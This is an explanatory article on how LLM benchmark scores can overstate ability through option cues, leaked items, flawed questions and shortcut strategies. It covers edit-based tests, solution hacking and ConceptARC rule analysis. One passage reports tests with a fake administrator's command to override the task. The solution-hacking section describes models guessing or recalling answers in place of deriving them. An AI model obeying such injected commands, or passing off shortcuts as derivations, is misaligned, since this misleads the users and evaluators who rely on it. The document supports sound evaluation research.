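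Shortcuts were less common than options-only scores had suggested. On TruthfulQA, the three LLMs answered 83% of items from the options alone, but BenchMarker classed only 6% as having shortcuts, because the LLMs had usually inferred the real question. The highest shortcut rate was 23%, on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations. BenchMarker may miss items that a model has memorised, because the model may recover the question. It may also wrongly report a shortcut when a model uses real knowledge to rule out false options but doesn't recover the question.

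Ten LLMs averaged 81% on the items found online and 76% on the others. Much of this gap comes from MMLU, where they scored 85% and 75%. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, the models scored lower on the items found online. An item's presence on the web is therefore weak evidence that a leak raised scores on it.

Writing errors had a clearer effect. The models averaged 75% on items with two or more errors and 83% on the rest, and removing the flawed items moved some models two places in the ranking of ten. Removing items with shortcuts or leaks left the ranking unchanged.

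Attempts to make a benchmark harder have also introduced errors. In MMLU-Pro, the share of items with a correct option marked wrong rose from 10% to 22%. For one question about how much an element's atomic number changes, the official answer is "zero", but an LLM had added "does not change" as a wrong option.

### Available cues and the cues a model uses

With the passage, the invented model gets 840 questions right. Comparing the two runs item by item gives this table.

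| | Right with passage | Wrong with passage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from options alone | 400 | 30 | 430 |
| Wrong from options alone | 440 | 130 | 570 |

This model cannot be the option-cue model, which would have scored 84% without the passage. It answered 410 more items correctly with the question and passage than without them. A run with the question but not the passage would show how much of that gain came from the passage.

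With the passage, the model correctly answered 93% of the items it had solved from the options alone and 77% of the others. It may have used the options in both runs, or those items may have been easier, so that a model reading carefully would have got most of them right anyway. The table is compatible with both explanations, so the evaluator cannot subtract 240 from 840 to get a score for reading.

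Even the figure of 240 is rough. If the model got all 240 of those items right with the passage, it also got at least 160 of the 190 lucky guesses right, or 84%. If only luck separated those 190 items from the 570 it missed without the passage, it should have got about 77% of each group right with the passage. The model could probably sometimes rule out one or two options and guess between the rest, but the estimate assumes that it either knows the answer or guesses blindly.

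Eltahir and colleagues measured how much a question's options help models that also have the passage. They took five questions about one QuALITY article, put all 20 options in a single list and asked the model to match each question to its answer. This should lower a model's score more if it relies on eliminating three poor alternatives than if it recognises the right answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4% to 46.7%. When the wrong options in the longer list came from unrelated articles, every model did at least as well as on the original test, so the list's length did not cause the drops. Both models had the same four options per question in the original test, but Qwen2.5-7B depended on them far more.

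Shashwat Goel, who worked on the options-only experiments with Chandak, argues that a cue can matter even if current models ignore it. Writing as shash42 in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, he reasons that once a benchmark becomes popular, developers train and adjust models to raise their scores on it, and exploiting the cue may be the easiest way to do that. He recommends deliberately optimising a small model for a benchmark before releasing the benchmark, to see what the model learns, but accepts that nobody can find every such flaw.

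Partial-input tests detect only shortcuts that work with part of the item missing. The hypothetical word-matching model, which starts from the sentence most like the question, needs the passage, the question and the options. Its accuracy would fall to chance if any of them were missing, as a careful reader's might, so the tests would not detect its shortcut. They would also miss the overlap heuristic that HANS exposed, which compares the words of two sentences and so needs both.

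## Changing the items to tell rival strategies apart

To find shortcuts that partial-input tests miss, evaluators can edit the items so that rival strategies give different answers. They can check whether a set of edits can do this before running any model, using a criterion from *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The criterion is that a test can measure a property only if strategies that differ in that property respond differently to at least one item.

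### The identification criterion

Let *H* be a list of strategies that a model might follow, and let *O* be the responses that a test records. Let τ(*h*) be what the evaluator wants to know about a strategy *h*. For example, τ(*h*) could be 1 if *h* uses the passage and 0 if it doesn't. Then *O* identifies τ if and only if every two strategies in *H* with different values of τ differ in at least one response in *O*.

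To prove this, suppose two strategies have different values of τ but give the same responses to every item. Any method of calculating τ from the responses gives the same value for both, so it is wrong about at least one. Now suppose there is no such pair. Then all the strategies that fit a given set of responses have the same value of τ, so the evaluator can determine τ from the responses.

The theorem does not depend on sample size. If two strategies give the same answer to every item of a certain kind, adding more of those items won't tell them apart, so the evaluator needs items of another kind.

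Cherep and colleagues describe a robotics study by Raffin and colleagues in which simple oscillators that ignored a robot's sensors were competitive with trained controllers on the usual walking benchmarks. Under sensor noise, the trained controllers did much worse, while the oscillators kept working.

### Target edits and control edits

The most useful changes to language items come in pairs. A *target edit* changes an item so that its correct answer changes, while a *control edit* is a comparable change that keeps the correct answer the same.

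In the invented item about the harbour town, the market moved "after the weekend ferry stopped running". A target edit could replace those words with "after the owner of the square began charging more on Saturdays", which makes "higher rents" the right option. A control edit could replace them with "after the islands lost their Saturday boat". With the question and the four options unchanged in both versions, the three invented models should answer as follows.

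| Model | Original | Control edit | Target edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Islanders could not get there | Islanders could not get there | Higher rents |
| Option-cue | Islanders could not get there | Islanders could not get there | Islanders could not get there |
| Leaked-answers | Islanders could not get there | The same, or a guess | The same, or a guess |

The model that saw leaked answers may guess when an item is reworded, because it may no longer recognise the item. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) relies on the same logic. A model that recalls an answer may fail on a paraphrase yet repeat the answer after the meaning changes, whereas a model that reasons should solve the paraphrase and change its answer when the meaning changes.

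The target edit separates the reading model from the other two. To separate the option-cue model from the leaked-answers model, the evaluator could make "higher rents" the longest option in the original item by extending it to "higher rents for anyone who kept a stall in the main square on a Saturday morning". The option-cue model would then switch to that option.

### Seven strategies on one test

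Luo and colleagues applied the criterion to small logic problems in which a statement is true, false or unknown given some facts and rules. In an invented example, all bakers rise early and Dana is a baker, so "Dana rises early" is true. Replacing "Dana is a baker" with "Dana is a painter" makes that statement unknown, while adding "Omar owns a boat" does not change the answer.

The model answers A, B or C, and there are six ways to assign those letters to the three answers. The evaluator can take the letter the model writes or the letter it gives the highest probability. Three versions of each problem, six letter assignments and two ways of reading the answer make 36 combinations, or *cells*.

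The researchers listed seven strategies. Only one of them, correct updating, has the property they wanted to measure.

| Strategy | Behaviour | What separates it from correct updating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct updating | Changes its answer exactly when the right answer changes | |
| Repetition | Gives its original answer to every version | Target edits |
| Fixed letter | Always gives the same letter | Target edits |
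| Reaction to any edit | Changes its answer after every edit | Control edits |
| Letter-dependent updating | Updates only under some letter assignments | All six assignments |
| Two reading-dependent strategies | Succeed when the evaluator reads probabilities but fail in writing | Target edits for one, the second way of reading for the other |

On the original problems, with one letter assignment and one way of reading, all seven strategies give the same correct answer. Adding target edits leaves three faulty strategies that still look like correct updating. Adding control edits leaves two, adding the second way of reading leaves one, and using all six letter assignments leaves none.

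Two of the 36 cells are enough to test whether a model updates correctly, such as a written answer to a target edit and a probability reading on a control edit. In one such pair, the target cell rules out four of the six faulty strategies and the control cell rules out the other two. The pair does not show which faulty strategy a model follows, and it is enough only because the listed strategies never make random mistakes, as real models do.

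The researchers then tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 48 sets of problems covering every possible change between true, false and unknown. The models answered 62.0% of the originals correctly. A response counted as selective if the model answered both the original and the target edit correctly and kept its original answer on the control edit. The models did this in only 32.4% of cases.

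Some gap is inevitable, because a selective response requires the model to be right on all three versions. A model that was right 62% of the time on each version, independently, would be right on all three only 24% of the time. The two figures alone therefore don't show that the models had trouble updating.

An earlier experiment on 24 sets of problems is more informative. When the models had answered the original problem correctly, they kept their answer on 91.8% of control edits but gave the new right answer on only 16.8% of target edits. They mostly failed by not changing their answer. However, every target edit made the right answer "unknown", so a tendency to avoid that answer would have produced the same pattern.

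Luo and colleagues limit their conclusions to these models and artificial problems. They also point out that their target edits replaced a fact while their control edits added one, so the two differed in length and wording as well as in their effect on the answer.

A larger problem is that the criterion covers only strategies that someone has listed. The hypothetical word-matching model would probably pass both edits to the harbour item, because they change the sentence it compares with the options. An evaluator who had not thought of word matching would conclude that the model understood the passage.

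### New numbers, new rules and irrelevant clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known experiment with edited items, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school word problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Changing the numbers is a target edit, because the answer changes but the steps stay the same, and changing the names is a control edit. Another version, GSM-NoOp, added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer.

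| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

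Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that LLMs imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning. The scores on questions with new names and numbers are weak support for such a broad claim. o1-preview scored 96% on only 100 original questions, which gives a standard error of about two points, so its fall of 3.3 points on the changed versions could be chance. The researchers acknowledge that their results would not be statistically significant under assumptions others have proposed.

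*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated this part of the experiment on 20 of the original 25 models. Its analysis let each template have its own difficulty, because an original and its 50 variants are not independent. The change in accuracy was significant for only eight models.

They also found that the new problems tended to contain larger numbers. After they adjusted for this, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For Phi-2, one of the eight, the drop also disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it had chosen the right steps but miscalculated.

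This reanalysis covers only older downloadable models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and a non-significant drop does not prove that there was no drop. Długosz and colleagues also left out the irrelevant clauses, which caused by far the largest drops. Those drops show that the models were easily misled but do not explain why. A model might have learned that every number in a school problem matters, which is usually true.

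Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 *counterfactual tasks*, which keep the general procedure of a familiar task but change one of its rules rather than its numbers. For example, 14 + 27 is 41 in ordinary base 10 but 42 in base 9, which has no digit 9. Other tasks swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops in chess, or used a version of the Python programming language that counts from one instead of zero.

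A model might fail such a task because it ignored the new rule, so the researchers added comprehension checks. For arithmetic, they asked for the number after a given one. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20. GPT-4 usually passed the checks, but it still did much worse on the counterfactual tasks than on the ordinary ones.

The models usually did better than chance under the new rules, and models that did better on an ordinary task tended to do better on its counterfactual version. The models also did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist, which fits these results better than a claim that the models only recited.

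### Shortcut Suite

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests LLMs for specific shortcuts. Its Shortcut Suite combines HANS items with MNLI items edited to add misleading negations, repeated phrases or a biblical style. The table gives some results for one of the HANS shortcuts, the subsequence heuristic. Each prompt included three worked examples.

| Model | Ordinary MNLI items | Heuristic gives the right answer | Heuristic gives the wrong answer |
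|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 35.6% | 100% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.8% | 99.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4 | 83.9% | 91.3% | 71.3% |

ChatGLM3's and LLaMA2's answers on the HANS items both fit the heuristic, but their results on ordinary items suggest different strategies. ChatGLM3 got about a third of ordinary items right, and each of the three answers is correct equally often, so it was probably answering "entailment" to almost everything. This is a real counterpart of the fixed-letter strategy. LLaMA2 did much better on ordinary items, which makes a shortcut specific to overlapping sentences more plausible.

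The edited items are harder to interpret. Adding a clause such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis lowered GPT-4's accuracy without worked examples from 85.6% to 54.3%. Part of this drop may have come from the strangeness of the text rather than the old association between negation and contradiction, because repeating a phrase such as "red is red" five times, with no negation, also lowered accuracy, to 67.4%. A better control would add a single clause of the same length without a negation.

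Asking the models to reason step by step often helped, but not always. It raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80.0% to 94.0% on items where the constituent heuristic is wrong, but lowered it from 73.5% to 61.3% on items where the subsequence heuristic is wrong.

### Results from 2026

Many changes of wording and layout now have little effect on the strongest models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used 13 methods to disguise problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students. For example, they reversed the word order or mixed two problems together. They explained how to decode the text wherever the model needed to know. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, two smaller downloadable models.

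The larger drops may have little to do with mathematical ability. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text wound back and forth across the rows of a grid, and 65% when it wound up and down the columns. The problems were the same, so the difference came from decoding them.

On some tests, irrelevant information also affects models much less than it used to. *DERELAB* (2026) gives models a series of updates and records whether they revise their conclusions. On the easier problems, irrelevant updates led Llama-3.1-8B to change its answer wrongly in 36.2% of turns, and GPT-5.1 in 0.9%. A model that never changed its answer would score a perfect 0%, so these rates mean little without a measure of how models respond to relevant updates. GPT-5.1's confidence shifted 1.29 times as much after relevant updates as after irrelevant ones. For Llama-3.1-8B the ratio was 0.68, meaning it reacted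 more to the irrelevant updates.

Changing the numbers in a problem can still reveal some familiarity with the original. *VeRA* (2026) compared the accuracy of 16 models on original problems from four benchmarks and on newly generated versions. The changes in accuracy differed between the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, although the edits to the two sets were about equally large. The paper attributes this difference to familiarity with specific problems. On one set of problems, accuracy fell by an average of only about 1.2 points.

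In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made 4,473 edited versions of the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, graded by the severity of the edit, and tested four models on them. The stronger models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled paraphrases, spelling mistakes and new formatting well. But every model's accuracy fell below 80% of its original level when the prompt included conflicting instructions, such as a fake administrator's command to override the task. A model that follows such a command may still be able to solve the problem, so these edits test which instructions it follows.

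All four models also did poorly when an edit made the problem impossible. In an invented example, someone with 9 apples gives away 12. Such edits are target edits because they change the right response from a number to an objection. The models usually calculated an answer anyway, although they reliably objected when essential information was missing.

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that irrelevant text still lowers model accuracy. It tested 38 models on 60 unpublished graduate economics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage that looked relevant and had a median length of 37 words. Each model answered every version five times. Adding the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 18. Thirty-seven models did worse, and Claude Sonnet 4 improved by a negligible 0.2 points. Models that reason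 before answering lost about as much accuracy as those that don't.

These problems are harder than school arithmetic, yet Akimitsu found the largest drops on the ones that the models rated as easy. The passages may have led the models to choose the wrong economic set-up before they began to calculate. But the experiment did not test equally long passages that were plainly harmless, so it cannot separate the effect of a misleading passage from that of extra text.

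*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) also gives examples of frontier models losing accuracy on edited olympiad-style problems. Experts made some of these edits by exploiting mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions. Because the examples were selected, they show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

Wrong answers can also provide information that the size of a score drop does not. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrites problems so that a quantity given in the original becomes the one to find. Models sometimes returned the original answer, a mistake the paper calls *answer anchoring*. In one case, a model correctly calculated the new answer, −1, then reasonably noted that a number of feet cannot be negative. But it then wrote that 100 − |−1| = 20, which was the original answer. An ordinary miscalculation would be unlikely to produce that number. Anchoring seemed to be weaker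 on newer benchmarks, as one would expect if models were recalling the original answers from memory.

### An example with 200 items

Suppose an evaluator takes 200 items from the invented reading benchmark and writes a control edit and a target edit for each. The model that scored 84% gets 168 originals, 164 control edits and 130 target edits right. It gets all three versions right for 118 items. The full pattern, also invented, follows.

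| Original | Control edit | Target edit | Number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 118 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 23 |

Both kinds of edit disturb the original wording, so the important comparison is between them. The model answered 34 fewer items correctly with target edits than with control edits, a difference of 17 percentage points.

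The evaluator should estimate the uncertainty by comparing the versions item by item. The model was right only on the control edit in *b* = 42 items and only on the target edit in *c* = 8. With *n* = 200, the standard error of the difference is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, or about 3.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 24 points. Treating the two versions as unrelated tests would give a larger standard error, 4.3 points, because it ignores that hard items tend to be hard in both versions.

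In 44 of its 70 errors on the target edits, the model chose the option that had been correct before the edit. That is far more than the 23 or so, give or take 4, expected if its errors had spread evenly over the three wrong options.

The other 26 errors average 13 for each of the two remaining wrong options. If ordinary mistakes also led the model to choose the old answer 13 times, roughly 31 repeats, or 15% of the 200 items, need another explanation.

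Those repeats could come from either a cue in the options or a memory of the leaked answer. The evaluator can test which by rewriting the options so that the old answer is no longer the longest. If the repeats mostly disappear, the model was probably using the cue.

The 118 items with three right answers are evidence in the model's favour, because a model that ignored the passage could follow the target edits only by luck. But the word-matching model could also pass many of these items, so the model being tested did not necessarily understand all 118.

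### Other reasons for a drop

Before attributing the 17-point gap to a shortcut, the evaluator has to consider whether the target edits were harder. The most direct check is to give both kinds of edit to people who have not seen the originals. If they score 5 points lower on the target edits, difficulty could explain part of the gap.

Human scores can't fully show whether an edit made an item harder for a model, because the edit may not make it harder for a person. The evaluator can also measure features that might add difficulty and adjust for them, as Długosz and colleagues did with the size of the numbers.

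An item's difficulty sometimes depends on the model's strategy. Wu and colleagues asked models for a particular note of a well-known melody in an unfamiliar key. A model that has stored the tune as a pattern of intervals can answer directly, but one that has stored it in the usual key has to find the note and then transpose it. The second model's task is harder because its knowledge is tied to the familiar version, so adjusting for all the extra difficulty would hide what the test was designed to detect.

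Faulty edits can produce the same pattern as a shortcut. If the edited harbour passage still mentioned the lost ferry elsewhere, "shoppers from the islands could no longer get there on a Saturday" might remain a defensible answer. Ten such mistakes among the 200 target edits could account for 10 of the 44 repeats.

Luo and colleagues had two reviewers label 96 edited items without seeing the expected answers, and the reviewers agreed on every item. Mirzadeh and colleagues, who had 5,000 items, used automatic checks and read ten examples from each template. They also reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. This review can reveal a wrong answer key, but not an ambiguous item on which two or more models happen to choose the expected answer.

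Small score differences are more likely than large ones to be due to chance. The model's fall from 168 correct answers on the originals to 164 on the control edits is 2 points, with a paired standard error of about 2, so it may be due to chance. Repeating the test also helps, since a model may answer the same item differently on another run, but five runs of one item shouldn't be counted as five separate items. Akimitsu therefore calculated the uncertainty from the variation between problems and between models, rather than treating all 45,402 answers as independent.

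Finally, the model may not have attempted the edited item. Claude 4.6 Opus lost an average of 52% of its accuracy in the experiment by Golikov and colleagues, who found that it had refused most of the prompts involving rearranged symbols. They suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the disguised text as an attack. The answer format can cause a similar problem. In the first experiment by Luo and colleagues, 140 of Llama's 144 sets of written answers were invalid, compared with 5 of 144 when the researchers read its probabilities instead. Researchers can avoid mistaking refusals and invalid answers for failures to reason by counting them separately from wrong answers.

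## Reading how the model reached its answers

When evaluators edit test items, they can infer a model's strategy only from its answers. Many LLMs also write out their working, which evaluators can mark too. For the item about the harbour town, one model might write that islanders had lost their weekend ferry, while another might write that the first option is the most specific. Both choose the right answer, but only the first explanation draws on the passage.

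### Solution hacking

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) marked solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems in this way. They use *solution hacking* to mean reaching the right answer by a shortcut that replaces the reasoning a problem is meant to test.

For a problem *q*, let *C*(*q*) be the ability it targets, and let *M*(*q*) be the set of methods that experts accept as ways of using that ability. *M*(*q*) can include methods that differ from the official solution. A solution with the right final answer is a hack if, at an essential step, it relies on a shortcut outside *M*(*q*). In practice, this means that three things are true of it:

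1. The shortcut replaces a step that the problem is meant to test, not an incidental one.
2. The shortcut bypasses the targeted ability instead of using it in an unusual way.
3. The reasoning does not establish the answer, but only shows that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

One chemistry problem was to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulphate from memory, confirmed that it fitted and stopped. It never calculated the percentages for the obvious rivals, thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%). Another solution, to a similar problem, first derived an equation for the masses from the data, then tried iron, checked every condition and used the equation to exclude other metals. Ren and colleagues count the thallium solution as a hack and the iron solution as clean, although both involved trying a substance.

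Guessing a formula was the most common hack in physics (66% of cases), and guessing the answer was the most common in chemistry (60%). The hacks in mathematics were more varied and included numerical searches and patterns extended from a few cases. Sometimes the hack was explicit. In one solution about the shape of a hanging elastic rope, the model switched from analysing the forces to using a "known fact", and wrote "I've seen this."

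### When search is a legitimate method

Ren and colleagues' definition depends on the role a technique plays in a solution, not on the technique itself. This is their reply to the concern that it may seem unfair to penalise a model for searching for solutions or testing candidates, since mathematicians and chemists do the same.

| Technique | Hack | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| Testing candidates | Checking a remembered answer without excluding its rivals | Testing candidates with a conclusive check, where experts accept that method |
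| Using a known formula | Asserting the formula that the solver should derive | Citing an established theorem and applying it correctly |
| Working through cases | Inferring a general rule from a few cases | Covering every case, or proving the rule |
| Calculating numerically | Searching for an answer that calls for an analytical derivation | Checking a result after deriving it |

This reply is good in principle, but the paper's main mathematical example shows how hard it can be to apply. The problem is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 to see which were prime. It then multiplied runs of six primes until one product matched.

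Ren and colleagues classify this as a hack because the search replaced a derivation from number theory. But every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves that the model had found the right six primes. The paper elsewhere treats a conclusive check like this as a mark of legitimate candidate testing. A mathematician could reasonably call the solution clean unless the problem was clearly meant to test some other technique.

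An evaluator therefore has to decide what each item tests before marking the solutions, because some items are meant to test memory. An early version of the researchers' marking instructions flagged 75.5% of the solutions to general-knowledge questions, even though those questions call for recalling the answer. The researchers recommend using the method only where the problem is meant to test a derivation.

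Checking each step for mistakes is not a substitute for judging the overall strategy. A numerical search can avoid the reasoning of interest without making any errors, and a sound derivation can contain a small slip. A step checker that ignored the overall strategy flagged 53% of the solutions that were both correct and clean.

### How often models hack, and how well a judge can tell

To get reliable labels for measuring how common hacking is, the researchers had PhD-level experts read 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without knowing which model had written them. The experts classed 35.2% as hacks. That percentage is not an estimate of the usual rate, because the researchers deliberately included many solutions that an earlier automatic judge had flagged. Only one expert labelled each solution, so the labels also depend partly on individual judgement.

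The same three LLMs then judged a much larger set of solutions as a panel. The panel flagged a solution if at least two judges called it a hack. No model judged its own work, so when a panel member had written the solution, both of the other judges had to call it a hack. The panel matched the experts' labels 75.4% of the time, whereas calling every solution clean would have matched about 65%.

The researchers ran the panel on problems at three levels of difficulty.

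| Problems | All models tested | Strongest current model in each family |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Competition | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), written by experts to be very hard for AI | 37.4% | 26.3% |

These percentages count flagged solutions whether or not the final answer was right, so 37.4% is not the share of correct HLE answers that were hacks. Across the competition and HLE problems together, the panel flagged between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1, a much older model) of each model's correct answers.

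Difficulty is probably not the only cause of the rise. The panel flagged 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a very hard physics benchmark whose answers are formulas, but 42% on the mathematics part of HLE. The gap may exist because a whole number is easier to guess and check than a formula, though Ren and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative.

They also describe all their rates as lower bounds, because the panel flagged only 61% of the hacks that experts had confirmed. But it also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts had called clean. If those error rates held for a set in which experts would classify a share *p* as hacks, the panel would flag 0.61*p* + 0.17(1 − *p*), which is more than *p* whenever *p* is below about 30%. The error rates can't be the same everywhere, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of all textbook solutions. The researchers' own correction, based on the earlier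 judge's errors, raised the estimates for the three strongest of the original models in every subject. The panel therefore probably undercounts hacks on hard problems, but a low rate for a particular model could be an overestimate or an underestimate.

### A ranking that depends on the solutions

*Derivation-adjusted accuracy* (DAA) is the share of all items on which the answer is right and the solution is not a hack. It equals accuracy multiplied by the share of right answers whose solutions are not hacks. For GPT-5.5, that is 48.1% × 0.79, or 38.0%.

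| Model | Accuracy | Right answers flagged as hacks | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy, but Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has the highest DAA. Gemini also has a higher DAA than GPT-5.5, although the rule about panel members made its solutions harder to flag. All three judges voted on GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3, so that rule can't explain why those two switch order.

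Kimi-K3 gave no response on 7.2% of the items, which might explain part of its lead in DAA. If the published figures leave those items out, and Kimi-K3 would have failed them all, its DAA would drop from 41.7% to 38.7% (41.7% × 0.928), almost level with GPT-5.5. Each percentage is also based on only about 320 solutions per model, which gives it a standard error of nearly 3 points. GPT-5.5's lead in accuracy and Kimi-K3's lead in DAA could both be due to chance.

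DAA is useful to someone who wants to know how well a model derives scientific results. A chemist who only needs the name of a salt, and has another way to confirm it, may care more about accuracy.

A model that hacked a problem might still have been able to solve it properly. To test this, Ren and colleagues told three models not to take shortcuts and allowed them to reply that they could not solve a problem rigorously. With the strictest instructions, the share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. DAA also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%, although it should have risen if the models could have derived most of the answers they had been hacking.

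However, the instructions may have been too strong. In physics, where few of the right answers had been hacks, DAA fell from 26.7% to 20.9%, so some sound solutions were lost along with the shortcuts. Milder instructions, which allowed enumeration where it was the intended method, left overall DAA almost unchanged at 35.1%.

### Marking explanations on the reading benchmark

An evaluator could do something similar with the invented reading benchmark, on which the model got 840 of 1,000 items right. The evaluator asks the model to explain each answer and quote the part of the passage it relies on, then randomly samples 100 correct answers. Two people check whether the passage supports each explanation. An explanation fails if, for example, the quoted sentence is irrelevant or the reasoning relies only on the wording of the options.

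If 18 of the 100 fail, an estimated 82% of the 840 correct answers, or about 689, have support in the passage. That is about 69% of all 1,000 items.

With a sample of 100, the 82% has a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18 / 100), or 3.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 0.84 converts this to 3.2 points on the scale of the whole benchmark, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 63% to 75%. The evaluator would have to read about 400 explanations to halve the interval's width.

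The interval does not account for mistakes by the two readers. If an LLM did the marking, its mistakes could matter far more than the sample size. Suppose it flagged 18 explanations and had the panel's error rates against the experts' labels, flagging 61% of unsupported explanations and 17% of supported ones. If *p* is the share of explanations that are unsupported, solving 0.61*p* + 0.17(1 − *p*) = 0.18 gives *p* of about 2%, so nearly all the flags could be false alarms. If the LLM missed 39% of the unsupported explanations but raised no false alarms, *p* would be about 30%. The share of all items answered correctly with support would be about 82% in the first case and 59% in the second. An evaluator who uses an LLM judge therefore needs human labels for some of the same explanations, including some that the judge did not flag.

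The evaluator should also read some of the 160 wrong answers. If the model found the right sentence but chose the wrong letter, its score understates how well it read. The grid puzzles of Beger and colleagues provide real examples of scores that overstate or understate a model's ability.

### What the rules behind the grid puzzles revealed

The puzzles come from ConceptARC, which covers 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten tasks with three test grids each, for a total of 480 test grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a transformation, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

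Beger and colleagues gave the puzzles to three 2025 models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both as images and as text with digits for colours. They asked the models for the rule as well as the finished grid. For comparison, they used unpublished data from an earlier study in which people recruited online saw the images.

The team sorted the rules into three classes. An *intended* rule captures the concept the puzzle was designed around. An *unintended* rule fits the worked examples but relies on some other pattern, and a *wrong* rule doesn't fit the examples. One researcher classified each rule and another reviewed the classification. Four people also independently classified a subset of 192 rules. Pairs of raters agreed 84.8% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.70.

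The table gives the results when the models could run Python. The last column counts intended rules on all the puzzles, including those where the finished grid was wrong. For text, it is calculated from the paper's other percentages.

| Solver and input | Correct grids | Intended rule, among correct grids | Unintended rule, among correct grids | Wrong rule, among correct grids | Intended rule, all grids |
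|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 57.3% |
| Claude, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 57.5% |
| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 46.0% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 14.4% |
| Gemini, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 23.5% |
| People, images | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | Unknown |

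Without Python, Claude and Gemini scored five to six points higher on text, and o3's score barely changed. On images, all three scored between 4% and 6% without Python.

When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 solved about as many as people did, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. This was partly because the text used digits to represent colours. In one puzzle about "above and below", o3's rule depended on which colour had the larger number, which happened to work on the examples even though the numbering was arbitrary. In another puzzle, only two finished grids were plausible, so even a rule that missed the concept would produce the correct grid about half the time.

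Accuracy overstated competence only for o3 and Gemini. Claude gave the intended rule on 57.5% of text puzzles but solved 55.0%. Some of its answers failed because of their format, such as brackets around the rows. In the run without Python, accepting these answers would have raised its accuracy from 60.2% to 72.5%.

The comparison with people is also incomplete. The team could not classify 18.8% of the rules that people gave with correct grids, and the earlier study had collected no rules for incorrect grids. About 9% of the human rules that the team could classify were unintended or wrong. If all the unclassified rules were too, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People probably did rely on the intended concepts more often than o3, but that conclusion assumes that their unclassified rules resembled the classified ones.

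People also never saw the digits, and might have used them if they had. Beger and colleagues accept this, but reply that other researchers had taken high scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that these results undermine that inference. They do not consider an unintended rule a mistake. If the question is only whether a model can find a rule that fits the examples, o3's accuracy on text overstates its ability much less.

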